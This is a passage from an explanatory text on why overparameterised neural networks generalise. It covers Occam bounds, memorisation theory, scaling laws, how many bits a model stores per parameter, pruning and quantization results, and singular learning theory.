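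Adding parameters can reduce error, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the right prediction is always 0, but our only measurement is mistakenly 1. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In the training case, the first input is 0.1 and any others are 1. In new cases, each input is 1 or −1 at random. With only the first input, the weight must be 10 to fit the measurement, so every new prediction is off by 10.

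With two inputs, many pairs of weights fit the data. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, reaches the pair whose squares have the smallest sum if both weights start at zero. Those weights are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the typical error on new cases is about 1. With 100 inputs, the typical error is about 0.1.

All three models fit the training case perfectly, and the largest does best because it spreads the mistake over many small weights. But a model with no inputs, which always predicts zero, would make no error. So if error keeps falling as models grow past the size needed for a perfect fit, that doesn't show that the larger model has learned anything.

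### The answer from simplicity bias

Many models can fit the same training data perfectly, so how well a network predicts depends on which one training finds. The most popular explanation is simplicity bias. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that benign interpolation needs only a flexible model class, pressure to fit the data and a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit. He and Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), both say this preference is for functions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

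An idealised learner shows how this could work. Suppose it gives each L-bit program a weight of 2^−L, as Solomonoff's theory does, and has seen 500 of the 1,024 entries in the table for ten-bit parity. If a program that computes parity takes 64 bits, its weight is 2^−64. There are 2^524 possible tables that match the 500 entries, and a program that writes out any one of them takes about 1,024 bits. Together, these programs have a weight of about 2^524 × 2^−1,024 = 2^−500. The parity program outweighs them by a factor of about 2^436, so the learner predicts parity for the other 524 entries.

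If the 500 entries were coin flips, almost certainly no short program would fit them. The learner would have only the written-out tables, which split evenly between the two possible values for every unseen entry. It would fit the entries it had seen and do no better than chance on the rest, like Zhang's networks. So a learner with enormous capacity can still generalise when the data contain a pattern.

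Real networks differ from this learner, although Marty and colleagues found that small ones switch between features roughly when description lengths predict they will. The preference for simplicity doesn't always help. Damien Teney and colleagues traced it to the standard type of neuron, which outputs zero when its summed input is negative. They argue that networks of these neurons are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

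### A guarantee for one model at a time

The classical bound shares the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among N candidates. We can share it unequally instead. Before seeing any data, we fix a code for models in which no codeword begins another, and give a model with an L-bit description the share δ × 2^−L. The shares add up to at most δ, for the same reason that the codeword probabilities in MDL add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

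true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is often called the Occam bound. Models that fit every training example have a stronger version, because a model with true error ε gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Their true error is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Description length | Margin above training error | Margin if training error is zero |
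|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A network with a billion weights has the 10,000-bit margin if we can describe the network in 10,000 bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data.

We can apply the bound to the MNIST networks from the last section. At 32 bits per weight, the network took over 8.6 million bits. With 60,000 training images, the bound gives no information, because its margin over the training error is about 700 percentage points. The random-subspace method described a network in 290 numbers, or 9,280 bits. If that network's training error was about 10%, like its test error, the bound guarantees a true error of at most 33%. This is loose, but well below the 90% error of guessing among ten digits. The bound requires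 us to fix the architecture, the random directions and the number of directions before looking at the labels, or to add a few bits for choosing them afterwards.

The bound also distinguishes Zhang's two cases, which uniform convergence over the class can't do. A model that fits a million coin-flip labels almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe, so the bound in the last row of the table guarantees nothing better than guessing. A network trained on real labels may have a far shorter description, even though it comes from the same class.

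### Does the bound justify calling the explanation simplicity?

In the classical theory, capacity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. The newer explanations start from a property of an individual model, such as small weights, smoothness or a short program, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no comparable theorem for such properties, so they argue that calling them simplicity makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

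*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, as a clock's does at 12. We learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit all three observations, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends it to 9.

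The first candidate belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The other belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. If we choose the class before seeing the data, the classical theory gives the same bound on the chance of a lucky fit for both. Nearly everyone prefers the straight line, but that preference needs a justification from outside the theory, because the bound doesn't depend on which class is more likely to contain the truth.

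The Occam bound supplies a theorem of the kind that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. It relates L, the description length of an individual model, to that model's true error, whatever the source of the data. They object in a footnote that similar bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem. That is a good objection to anyone who claims to know before training that a network will generalise. After training, though, we can measure compressibility by compressing the network and counting the bits, as in the MNIST example.

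But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't depend on simplicity in the ordinary sense. The proof uses only the fact that few models can have short codewords. We could design a code that gives the cubic a short codeword and the straight line a long one, and the bound would still hold. This is the classical argument about lucky fits, except that the models get unequal shares of the allowed failure probability. The choice of language matters here, as it did for MDL. With a million examples, adding a 50,000-bit interpreter to a 10,000-bit description would raise the margin from 0.06 to 0.14.

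The bound also fails to explain benign interpolation when labels are noisy. To fit n yes-or-no labels of which 15% are randomly flipped, a model has to encode which ones are flipped, which takes about 0.61n bits. Even the stronger version of the bound then allows a true error of 42%, however large n is, when the true error might be close to 15%. Peter Bartlett and colleagues have a more promising account of this case. In linear regression and simplified networks, they split the learned function into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise with little effect on new predictions. L includes all the bits needed to describe the spikes, even though the spikes do little harm.

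The Occam bound can explain why a particular trained network generalises if the labels are fairly clean and we can find a short description of the network in a code fixed beforehand. It doesn't explain why real data have patterns with short descriptions in the codes people use, or why gradient descent finds those patterns.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to explain the patterns. They find the claim that the world is simple too strong and too general to explain much. Another explanation is that the way people collect and organise data makes simple patterns available, which seems less plausible for language gathered from the internet. A third approach is to study one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This approach doesn't provide a general principle,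 but researchers can test the explanation by measuring those regularities.

Ebtekar and colleagues keep the general principle but measure simplicity relative to everything the learner already has. "Text of Hamlet" is a sufficient description for a reader who owns the play, while someone else might need the whole text. They prove that, relative to this background, an idealised form of Solomonoff's predictor can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to prefer the codes we have. But the guarantee is only comparative, so if every available method predicts badly, the ideal one may also do so.

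No computer can run that predictor either. Sterkenburg gives a short argument, based on one by Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always adding a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Trained networks are computable, so each has patterns like this that it can't learn, even though a short addition to the network's own program would generate them.

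### Small weights and short programs

Gradient descent doesn't measure program length, so the preference for simple functions may come from the size of the weights instead. Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, and in the linear example gradient descent tends to find small weights even without it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between weight size and program length for one kind of network.

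Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, and let δ now stand for the spacing between the values that a weight may take. For any fixed power p of at least 1, Musat takes the smallest possible sum of |weight|^p over all networks that compute f, and shows that

smallest sum / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. With p = 2, the sum is the quantity that standard weight decay penalises.

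Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size and so adds at least 1 to the left side. A network with a small sum therefore has few non-zero weights, and listing their positions and values gives a short program that simulates it, so the smallest sum can't be much below the right side. Musat shows that it needn't be much above by storing the shortest program for f in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, then adding a small circuit that reads and runs it. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions. If a network has a million non-zero weights, each position takes about 20 bits to specify.

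The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly and can keep extending their working memory. Transformers are the standard architecture for language models, but most use a fixed stack of layers instead of a loop. The network can be as large as necessary, but its weights must have a fixed precision and maximum size. The function must be computable and defined for every input.

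The convergence is also slow. For a program of about a million bits, the limit suggests about 52,000 non-zero weights, but Musat's formula for storing the program gives about 390,000. Even for a trillion bits, the formula gives about twice as many weights as the limit suggests. A more efficient construction might need fewer.

Musat also converts the weight sum into a description length, which gives an Occam bound that depends on the sum and not on the size of the network. This weakens the claim that small weights have no proven connection to generalisation, though the proof again works by counting short codewords. The bound could be very loose for ordinary trained networks. Suppose a looped network has a million weights of typical size 0.02, stored in steps of 0.001. With p = 2, each weight adds 20² = 400 to the sum, giving a description length of about 11 billion bits. Storing the same weights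 directly takes only 11 million bits if they can range from −1 to 1.

The theorem shows that small weights and short programs can coincide, but leaves open how often they do in practice. It is about the network with the smallest possible weights, and Musat doesn't show that training finds that network. The result also doesn't carry over to typical weights. As looped networks with independent random weights get larger, either the chance that the weights have a small total goes to zero or almost none of the networks ever produce any output. Musat notes that Mingard and colleagues had more positive results for random weights in networks without loops, but the theorem doesn't cover those networks.

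### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

A dispute in finance shows how hard it can be to tell what a large model has learned. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable stock-market returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In the discussion-paper version, they attributed much of the gain to the large models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

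Their most striking model used 15 variables, including the previous month's return and measures such as the ratio of dividends to prices. It took random weighted sums of these variables and applied sines and cosines to them to make 12,000 new inputs. It then fitted a weight for each input using the previous 12 months of returns, and predicted the next month. Twelve observations are so few that if we used them to test a single rule for whether the market will rise, fixed in advance, the classical bound would give a margin of 35 percentage points, even if the months were independent.

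Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that when a model has more inputs than observations and the fit uses the smallest input weights, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. The weights in this sum depend on how similar the 15 variables are now to their values in each of those months. Apart from a rescaling step that Nagel corrects for separately, the similarity between two months is close to e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between their variables. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

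Most of the variables change slowly, so last month is usually the most similar and its return gets the most weight. The forecast therefore follows recent returns, which investors call momentum. When the variables are volatile, all the past months look less similar and the bets get smaller. This would happen whether or not smaller bets were profitable, though it can look like foresight when it happens before a recession.

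Nagel then wrote a simple rule with the same behaviour. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before that 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the 15 variables. The rule's information ratio, which measures abnormal return relative to risk, was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model. After Nagel accounted for the market and the simple rule, the large model's abnormal return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

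The large model could still have learned from the data that momentum is profitable. To test this, Nagel changed the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from the returns should have switched direction, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. Nagel also altered the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive information while keeping their slow changes and their volatility. The model earned nearly the same abnormal returns. These tests are strong evidence that the model succeeded because of how it weights similar months and because momentum happened to work in the historical data. Almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

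In a June 2025 draft, Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion". Kelly and Malamud replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the recent challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguished nominal complexity from effective complexity and stressed that small samples limit what a model can learn. Separately, Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts from many random sets of inputs before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud argued in response that averaging many small models produces what is effectively a complex model.

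Nagel's tests undermine the claim that this model found a signal in 12 months of returns, but they don't contradict their proof that more parameters can help when there is a signal to find.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, repeated the exercise with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. They found double descent, with error peaking when the number of parameters matched the number of months and falling as they added more parameters. But predicting the average of past returns gave a lower error than the unpenalised model at every size. They also proved that if the inputs contain no information about returns, the best penalty on the weights is infinite, which leaves only the average. In the small example with one mistaken measurement, adding inputs also reduced the damage, but using none was better.

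Guo and colleagues explain the original profits somewhat differently from Nagel. The model of Kelly, Malamud and Zhou has no constant term, and its inputs don't average to zero, so its forecasts can follow the historical average return. When Guo and colleagues centred the inputs, the model lost its forecasting power. They think the historical average also explains the momentum strategies that Nagel examined. On either account, the large model's forecasts are much simpler to describe than you would expect from its 12,000 weights, but that doesn't make them good forecasts.

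## How much information must a model store to do its task?

Bartlett's account of noisy labels suggests that a network can fit its exceptions without doing much harm. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, goes further and argues that on many kinds of data a learner has to fit its exceptions, because one that doesn't will predict worse.

### Why a learner should memorise what it has seen once

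Feldman treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle. A few are common, and the many rare ones form a long tail, so a training set will contain exactly one example, or singleton, from many subpopulations. Feldman assumes that a learner often can't work out a singleton's label from the rest of the data.

One of his cases has a training set of 1,000 photographs with yes-or-no labels. Half of all photographs in the population come from 500 atypical subpopulations, each supplying one photograph in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 outlier subpopulations, each supplying one in a million. On average, the training set has 684 singletons, 184 from atypical subpopulations and 500 from outliers.

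Those 184 atypical subpopulations will supply 18.4% of new photographs. A learner that ignored its singletons would have to guess on these and get half of them wrong, lowering its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The 500 outliers will supply only 0.05% of new photographs, so memorising their labels would barely improve accuracy. But the learner has seen each of the 684 once and can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorise all 684 labels to get the 184 useful ones.

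The general result is that, on average,

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example, τ is about 0.00027, and 342 wrong guesses give the 9.2 points. Feldman also works through Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten equally common labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. Ignoring them adds about 7 points to a best possible error of about 15%.

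The argument depends on the shape of the tail, because ignoring singletons would add almost no error if every subpopulation were either very common or as rare as the outliers. It also depends on the labels being hard to predict, since a learner that had found the rule for parity wouldn't need to remember any entry in the table. Some labels can be wrong, though. Memorising a singleton still helps if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other.

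Under two-part MDL, memorising an unpredictable yes-or-no label doesn't shorten the total description, because storing the label in the model takes at least one bit and removes only one bit from the encoded data. Memorising does shorten the description under prequential coding, because a learner that remembers the first photograph from a subpopulation will predict the next one's label better.

Feldman counts a training example's label as memorised if the model is much more likely to get it right when trained on that example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), he and Chiyuan Zhang searched standard image datasets for such labels. Some of the examples were outliers or mislabelled, but others were correctly labelled and merely unusual. Training without the memorised examples made the networks significantly less accurate. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs in which removing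 one training image sharply reduced accuracy on a similar-looking test image, as the theory predicts. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) says it is the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts that study's results as support.

Privacy methods provide a rougher test, because they limit how much any one example can affect the model. In results that Feldman cites, these methods reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The noise they add may account for some of the loss, but the examples that private models get wrong tend to be unusual. Feldman expects compressing a model to reduce accuracy in a similar way, especially on rare groups.

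### When a learner must store irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner may have to store nearly all of a training example, including details irrelevant to the task, as well as its label, which is only a few bits.

In one task, each example is a string of bits from one of many clusters, and the learner must identify the cluster a new string came from. Strings in the same cluster have the same bits at certain fixed positions and random bits everywhere else. Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and each cluster fixes 300 of them. Two strings from the same cluster will agree at about 5,150 positions, and two from different clusters at about 5,000, give or take 50.

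After one example, the learner can't tell which 300 of the 10,000 positions are fixed, so it has to compare them all, even though the other 9,700 bits are random. If it kept only half of the string, it would find an average of 2,575 matches within a cluster and 2,500 between clusters, with a typical variation of 35. The gap would shrink from three times the typical variation to about twice, and the learner would confuse clusters more often.

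Brown and colleagues prove that, for n examples of d bits each, there are tasks on which every learner with close to the best possible accuracy produces a model M such that

I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d

The left side is the information the model contains about its training set X beyond what a perfect description P of the source provides. The positive constant c depends on how close the learner must get to the best accuracy. A model can't contain more information than its length in bits, so the same lower bound applies to its length, whatever its architecture or training method.

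This bound applies to learners with little data. After seeing many strings from one cluster, a learner could identify 20 of the fixed positions and store only those, which takes about 290 bits. A string from another cluster would match all 20 less than one time in a million. Brown and colleagues say that for some of their tasks, near-optimal models exist that are exponentially smaller than any model a learner could produce from its n examples. The learner needs the extra bits because it doesn't yet know which details matter, though the task itself may be fairly simple. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds that the learner must store data in settings where it has only one relevant example.

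The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for photographs and sentences, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* calls it unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The theorem shows that memorising irrelevant details need not be a defect of neural networks, but it doesn't establish how many bits a model of English needs.

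### From a long tail to a scaling law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar reasoning to skills and facts. They want to explain scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. (Quantization more often means storing weights with fewer bits, which is unrelated.)

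Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that learning it reduces the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A network that has learned the first n quanta could still reduce its loss by learning the rest. If L_n is its loss and L_∞ is the loss with every quantum learned, then

L_n − L_∞ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

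So the removable loss falls as a power of the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C of them, and the removable loss falls as N^−α.

The amount of data can instead limit how many quanta a network learns. If the network needs m examples of a quantum to learn it, then with D examples in total, the last quantum it can learn is the one that appears about m times. The number of quanta learned, n, is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

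Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. At that exponent, doubling the number of parameters removes 5.6% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. The frequencies of the quanta would fall as k^−1.083, which is close to the Zipf's law in Feldman's example.

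The model works on data designed to have the right structure. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks, each using a different set of three bits. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. The networks learned individual tasks fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how each would change the model's weights in training, treating each group as a possible quantum. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes rather than just one. This could mean that most tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process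 might be a more parsimonious explanation.

However, the scaling law doesn't require sudden learning. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents from a theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Both theories rely on a long tail. If language has one, a larger model can always learn something more, though each addition improves fewer predictions. This makes Sutton's claim about endless complexity more precise.

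### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many parameters a model needs to store facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These details and a pronoun contain 47.6 bits of information per person. For ten million people whose names are drawn from 160 million possible names, each name adds about 4 bits, so the biographies contain about 516 million bits in total.

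Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on these biographies and measured the loss on the names and attributes alone. That loss gives the number of bits a model still lacks, so the rest must be stored in its weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made no noticeable difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

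The two-bit figure applies to good training conditions. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with the same marker, much as a web page might start with its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no general pattern helps predict it. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across their models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter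 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision did not increase storage.

The figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues count every bit of the training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also have to learn the surrounding sentences and how to produce a fact from many different wordings. Training time probably matters too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model with 40,000 sequences to learn saw each one about 50,000 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each fact 1,000 times. Morris and colleagues say that the 2-bit estimate came from quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and tested quantization separately.

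Measurements from 2026 vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers trained on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. Both figures are what the training runs achieved, so longer or better training might store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but that range looks too narrow for models in general.

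Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could store 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes at 2 bits. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. These estimates are a large extrapolation, since the biggest models in the capacity tests of Morris and colleagues had only 20 million parameters.

Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even by the higher estimate, it has room for only about one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't contain anything close to a copy of its training data. But Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each.

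A shortage of storage may also help a model generalise. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. Double descent appeared as the dataset outgrew the models' capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for each passage has to learn patterns that many passages share.

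### Facts, procedures and external stores

Invented birthdays share no pattern that would allow compression, so each one adds to the amount a model must store. A general procedure can replace many stored answers, as when a one-line rule for parity replaces a table listing the answer for every input. Real facts fall between these two cases. For example, a person's surname gives some information about their birthplace, so a good model needs fewer bits to store the birthplace.

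If facts take up most of the space, we could move them out of the network. The ten million biographies fit in a 65-megabyte file, and a model that can write a query and read the answer doesn't need them in its weights. The network could then be much smaller, but the whole system would still contain the same 516 million bits. MDL would count the file as part of the model unless Alice and Bob already shared it. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case by finding the most similar training examples, and whose model, as Brown and colleagues note, is a description of the dataset.

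A file works best for facts that we can look up by name. The unusual photographs in Feldman's argument have no such label, so finding the stored bird photograph that most resembles a new one requires a good measure of similarity, which a system has to learn. The network also has to store enough information to detect when a query would help. Retrieval is therefore a good substitute for storing birthdays, but a poorer one for storing the information needed to interpret the query and its answer.

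Mixture-of-experts models also separate storage from computation, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a version with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in released models. Across 16 ordinary models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size improved factual recall by about the same amount, and mixture-of-experts models followed the same trend when plotted by total parameters.

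Model size helps especially with rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure topics with differing accounts. Between the 2-billion- and 397-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, the share of complete answers rose from 1.65% to 32.27%, and the share with no verified answer fell from 81.35% to 8.50%.

Reasoning seems to require a smaller model than factual knowledge does. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) separated what models retrieve from how reasoning then changes their answers. Both improved with size, but knowledge improved more and kept improving, while the gains from reasoning came mainly between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Much of that early gain came from models changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones by overthinking. These results apply to the model families tested and don't rule out further reasoning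 gains in larger models with better training. The bits-per-parameter experiments don't show how much capacity reasoning needs, because they tested storage of facts and random strings, not procedures.

Reasoning also helps models recall facts, so we can't cleanly separate the two. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning let models produce facts that they failed to produce without it, even after many attempts. Less capable models benefited more. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights, and tests that count only correct answers may underestimate how much a model has stored.

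*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts tested at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98%, but they failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with reasoning. More storage would therefore help such models very little with facts like these, though even the largest models may lack rarer facts.

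## How much of a trained model can be removed?

Capacity tests measure how much information a network can store, but not how much it needs to perform its task. To find out how much it needs, researchers compress a trained network and test what it can no longer do. If the network still works at a quarter of its original size, it needs at most a quarter of its original bits. If it stops working, we learn less, because a better compression method might have succeeded.

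### Four ways to shrink a network

Pruning sets weights to zero. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 0.01c + 1, removing the 0.01c term changes the output little unless c is often large. Many pruning methods therefore run sample text through the network first to see which inputs are large. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to one of them. Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce the outputs of the original. The student often starts as a pruned copy of the original.

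Lossless compression leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Language models often store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the remaining digits. If the weights follow a bell curve, most lie within a few powers of two of one another, so the power of two carries only about 2.5 bits of information. A code with short symbols for the common powers would then need about 10.5 bits per weight, shrinking a 16-gigabyte model to about 10.5 gigabytes. Algebra can also remove some weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) began their tests by taking weights that only rescale a layer's input and merging them into the layer itself, which computes the same function with slightly fewer numbers.

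*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the three lossy methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows one version of each method. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and Global-MMLU-Lite is a similar exam in 14 languages. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics.

| Version | Size of weights | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
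|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 GB | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 9 GB | 48.3 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 4 GB | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| Distilled to half size (Minitron-Width) | 8 GB | 58.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 12.4 |

(The sizes are estimates from the number of weights and the bits for each. Real files are somewhat larger, because these methods usually leave some weights untouched. The pruned model needs 8 GB for the surviving weights and 1 GB to record which ones survived.)

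Quantization removed three quarters of the bits and did little harm on most of these tests, while pruning removed less than half and did much more damage. Many of the bits in the uncompressed network therefore store unnecessary precision, but the useful information is spread over so many weights that deleting half of them does substantial damage.

The result depends on the network, though. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half of Qwen 2.5 7B in the same way, its GSM8K score fell only from 86.7 to 74.9, and its MMLU score from 71.8 to 66.7. The two models are nearly the same size, so we can't judge from size alone how much of a model we can remove.

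How much can be removed also depends on the task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of identical size to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, either 0 from 7, which is easy, or 7 from 9, which is harder. When the researchers replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign, the networks trained on the easy task stayed fairly accurate, while those trained on the harder task fell to chance accuracy.

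Deleting the smallest weights before reducing the rest to their signs restored much of the accuracy lost on hard tasks. This probably helped because keeping only the signs gives a weight of 0.001 as much influence as a weight of 1, so the smallest weights add noise. Jankowski and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on finding names in text. They could reduce its deeper layers to signs without losing accuracy, but its earliest layers were sensitive to this change.

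### Why the parameter count overstates complexity

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and training has set the outgoing weight to zero. The neuron then has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any values. All 1,001 weights count as parameters, but only the outgoing weight needs a specific value.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this kind of freedom. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds the loss at the trained weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings for which K(w) is at most ε. As ε gets small,

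V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby settings work about as well.

With one weight and K(w) = w², the weight must lie between −√ε and √ε. The length of that range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With two weights and K(w) = w₁² + w₂², the allowed settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a model with d weights has λ = d/2.

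Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights has a measurable effect. Regular models have λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Neural networks are not regular, so they can have a smaller λ. The unused neuron's 1,001 weights contribute only 1/2 to λ, because only the outgoing weight matters. The same number of weights in a regular model would contribute 500.5.

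The coefficient also appears in the description length. Instead of sending exact weights, Alice can tell Bob which region of weight space to use. If the region fills a fraction V of the whole space, its codeword takes log₂(1/V) bits, so larger regions have shorter codewords. With n examples, the loss in the best regions varies by roughly 1/n, because finer distinctions describe only noise. Putting ε = 1/n into the formula for V(ε) gives a model description of about λ log₂ n bits.

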